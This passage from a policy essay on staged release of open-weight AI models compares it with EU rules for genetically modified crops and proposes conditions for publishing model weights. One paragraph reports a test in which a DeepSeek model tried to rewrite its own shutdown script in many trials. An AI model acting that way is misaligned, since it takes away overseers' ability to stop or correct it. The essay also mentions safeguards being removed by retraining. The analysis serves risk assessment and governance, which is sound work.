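Genetically modified organisms are a closer comparison for open-weight models, because a known company decides to release something that may then reproduce. The main EU law on such releases, a directive from 2001, requires developers to start in the laboratory or greenhouse, move to field trials and then apply to sell the organism. At each step, they may loosen containment and increase the scale only if the results of the previous step show that this is safe enough. Permission to sell lasts at most ten years, and the company must apply to renew it.

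The application must include a monitoring plan with two parts:

- **Case-specific monitoring** tests the assumptions in the risk assessment, such as the assumption that pests will not quickly become resistant to a crop.
- **General surveillance** looks for harm that the assessment did not anticipate.

The trigger for the invented assistant is case-specific because it counts one harm that the company foresaw. There is no equivalent of general surveillance, which would mean collecting reports from doctors, teachers and users about problems the company did not foresee.

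The EU's record comes almost entirely from one crop, a maize called MON 810 that produces a protein toxic to corn borer caterpillars. Farmers grow it mainly in Spain. Yearly reports from the company that sells it have shown no harm to people or the environment, and the European Food Safety Authority has generally accepted that conclusion. But the authority criticized the monitoring year after year. It found that the company collected too few caterpillars to detect resistance to the protein early enough.

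General surveillance relied largely on questionnaires to about 250 farmers a year. Even if none of them reported a problem, by the 3/*n* rule used earlier, it could still affect up to about 1.2 percent of farms. Farmers may also not notice subtle changes.

Surveillance can also miss an organism that nobody approved. The Finnish plant scientist Teemu Teeri noticed orange petunias outside Helsinki's railway station and found that they contained foreign DNA. In the 1980s, German researchers had put a maize gene into petunias to produce that color. Garden centers had sold such petunias for years without approval. In 2017 Finland told sellers to remove them, and other countries then found them too. The petunias appear to be harmless, but monitoring plans could not have found them because those plans cover only approved products.

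The step-by-step approach works only if the early steps are contained, because even a trial can start an invasion. In Oregon, the Scotts company tested a golf-course grass that could survive the weedkiller glyphosate. Wind carried its pollen, and in 2004 government scientists reported offspring as far as 21 kilometers from the test area. Scotts paid a $500,000 penalty in 2007, but the grass still grows wild in the region.

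The EU's caution also restricted farmers. More than half of its member countries have banned growing MON 810 in all or part of their territory, and critics argue that the rules have kept useful crops from farmers. The lack of observed harm can't settle that dispute, because we would see no harm whether the rules had prevented it or the crop had been safe all along.

### Triggers before publication

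A wind farm is a reasonable model for a hosted assistant, because the company can slow or stop either one when monitoring finds harm. The rules on modified organisms fit open weights better, because the main decision comes before a step that nobody can reverse. Published weights fail the New Zealand court's condition that harm can be remedied before it becomes irreversible. The most important triggers are therefore the green ones, which set the conditions for releasing the weights.

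DeepSeek has adopted part of this approach. On December 3, 2026, it published a policy that requires separate approvals for hosted and open-weight releases. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes the policy as a framework of conditions for future releases. The policy goes beyond the capability thresholds in other companies' frameworks by considering the method of release separately.

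In a recent test by Concordia AI, a safety organization, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of trials without the provider's guardrails and 12 percent with them, according to ChinaTechNews. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without those guardrails, so the higher figure is the relevant one for open release.

DeepSeek will also compare each candidate with the strongest open model and with leading closed ones. This makes sense because withholding a model achieves little if people can already download an equally capable one. But every release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of small steps could lead to a model that no developer would have published all at once. Adding a fixed limit on certain capabilities would prevent this.

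The company behind the invented assistant could plan four stages for a model whose weights it hopes to publish:

1. Vetted partners use the model under contract.
2. The public uses it on the company's servers, with filters and a cap on the number of users.
3. Outside testers receive the weights under strict security and try to remove the safeguards by retraining the model.
4. The company publishes the weights.

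Developers already use the first stage for some models. Mythos 5 went only to selected partners, and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in the same way.

The second stage needs a stricter threshold for a model that will be published than for one that will stay hosted. If filters cut harmful replies by 70 percent, the same proportion as in Concordia's test, a hosted rate of 12 harmful conversations per million would rise to 40 without them, twice the ceiling of 20. For the rate to stay below 20 after publication, the hosted rate has to be below 6. With the monitoring described earlier, the company could show this with 90 percent confidence if it confirmed no more than nine harmful conversations in four weeks. The 70 percent comes from a very different behavior, so the company would have to measure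 its own figure in the third stage.

Some developers wait less than four weeks before publishing a model's weights. Moonshot, for example, planned to publish K3's within ten days of unveiling the model. Users lose some benefits during a longer wait, but they can use the hosted version in the meantime.

Some limits of staged release would remain even if each stage lasted longer. People who plan to misuse a model have good reason to wait until the weights are released, so hosted use may reveal little about them. A hosted model's capabilities can also spread through distillation, much as pollen escaped from the Oregon trial. If a model's capabilities would be catastrophic when misused, only the stage with vetted partners is reasonably contained, and a developer may have to stop there.

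Regulators may get some warning from other companies' models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If monitoring shows that people are using a leading hosted model for a new kind of fraud, regulators have perhaps several months before an open model can do the same. In that time they could prepare banks and set conditions for open release, much as California benefited from Monaco's experience.

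Developers can still set triggers for the period after publication, but the action has to apply to their next model. A developer could commit that if investigators link its open model to a stated number of serious attacks, it will keep its next model hosted until outside testers confirm that the safeguards survive retraining.
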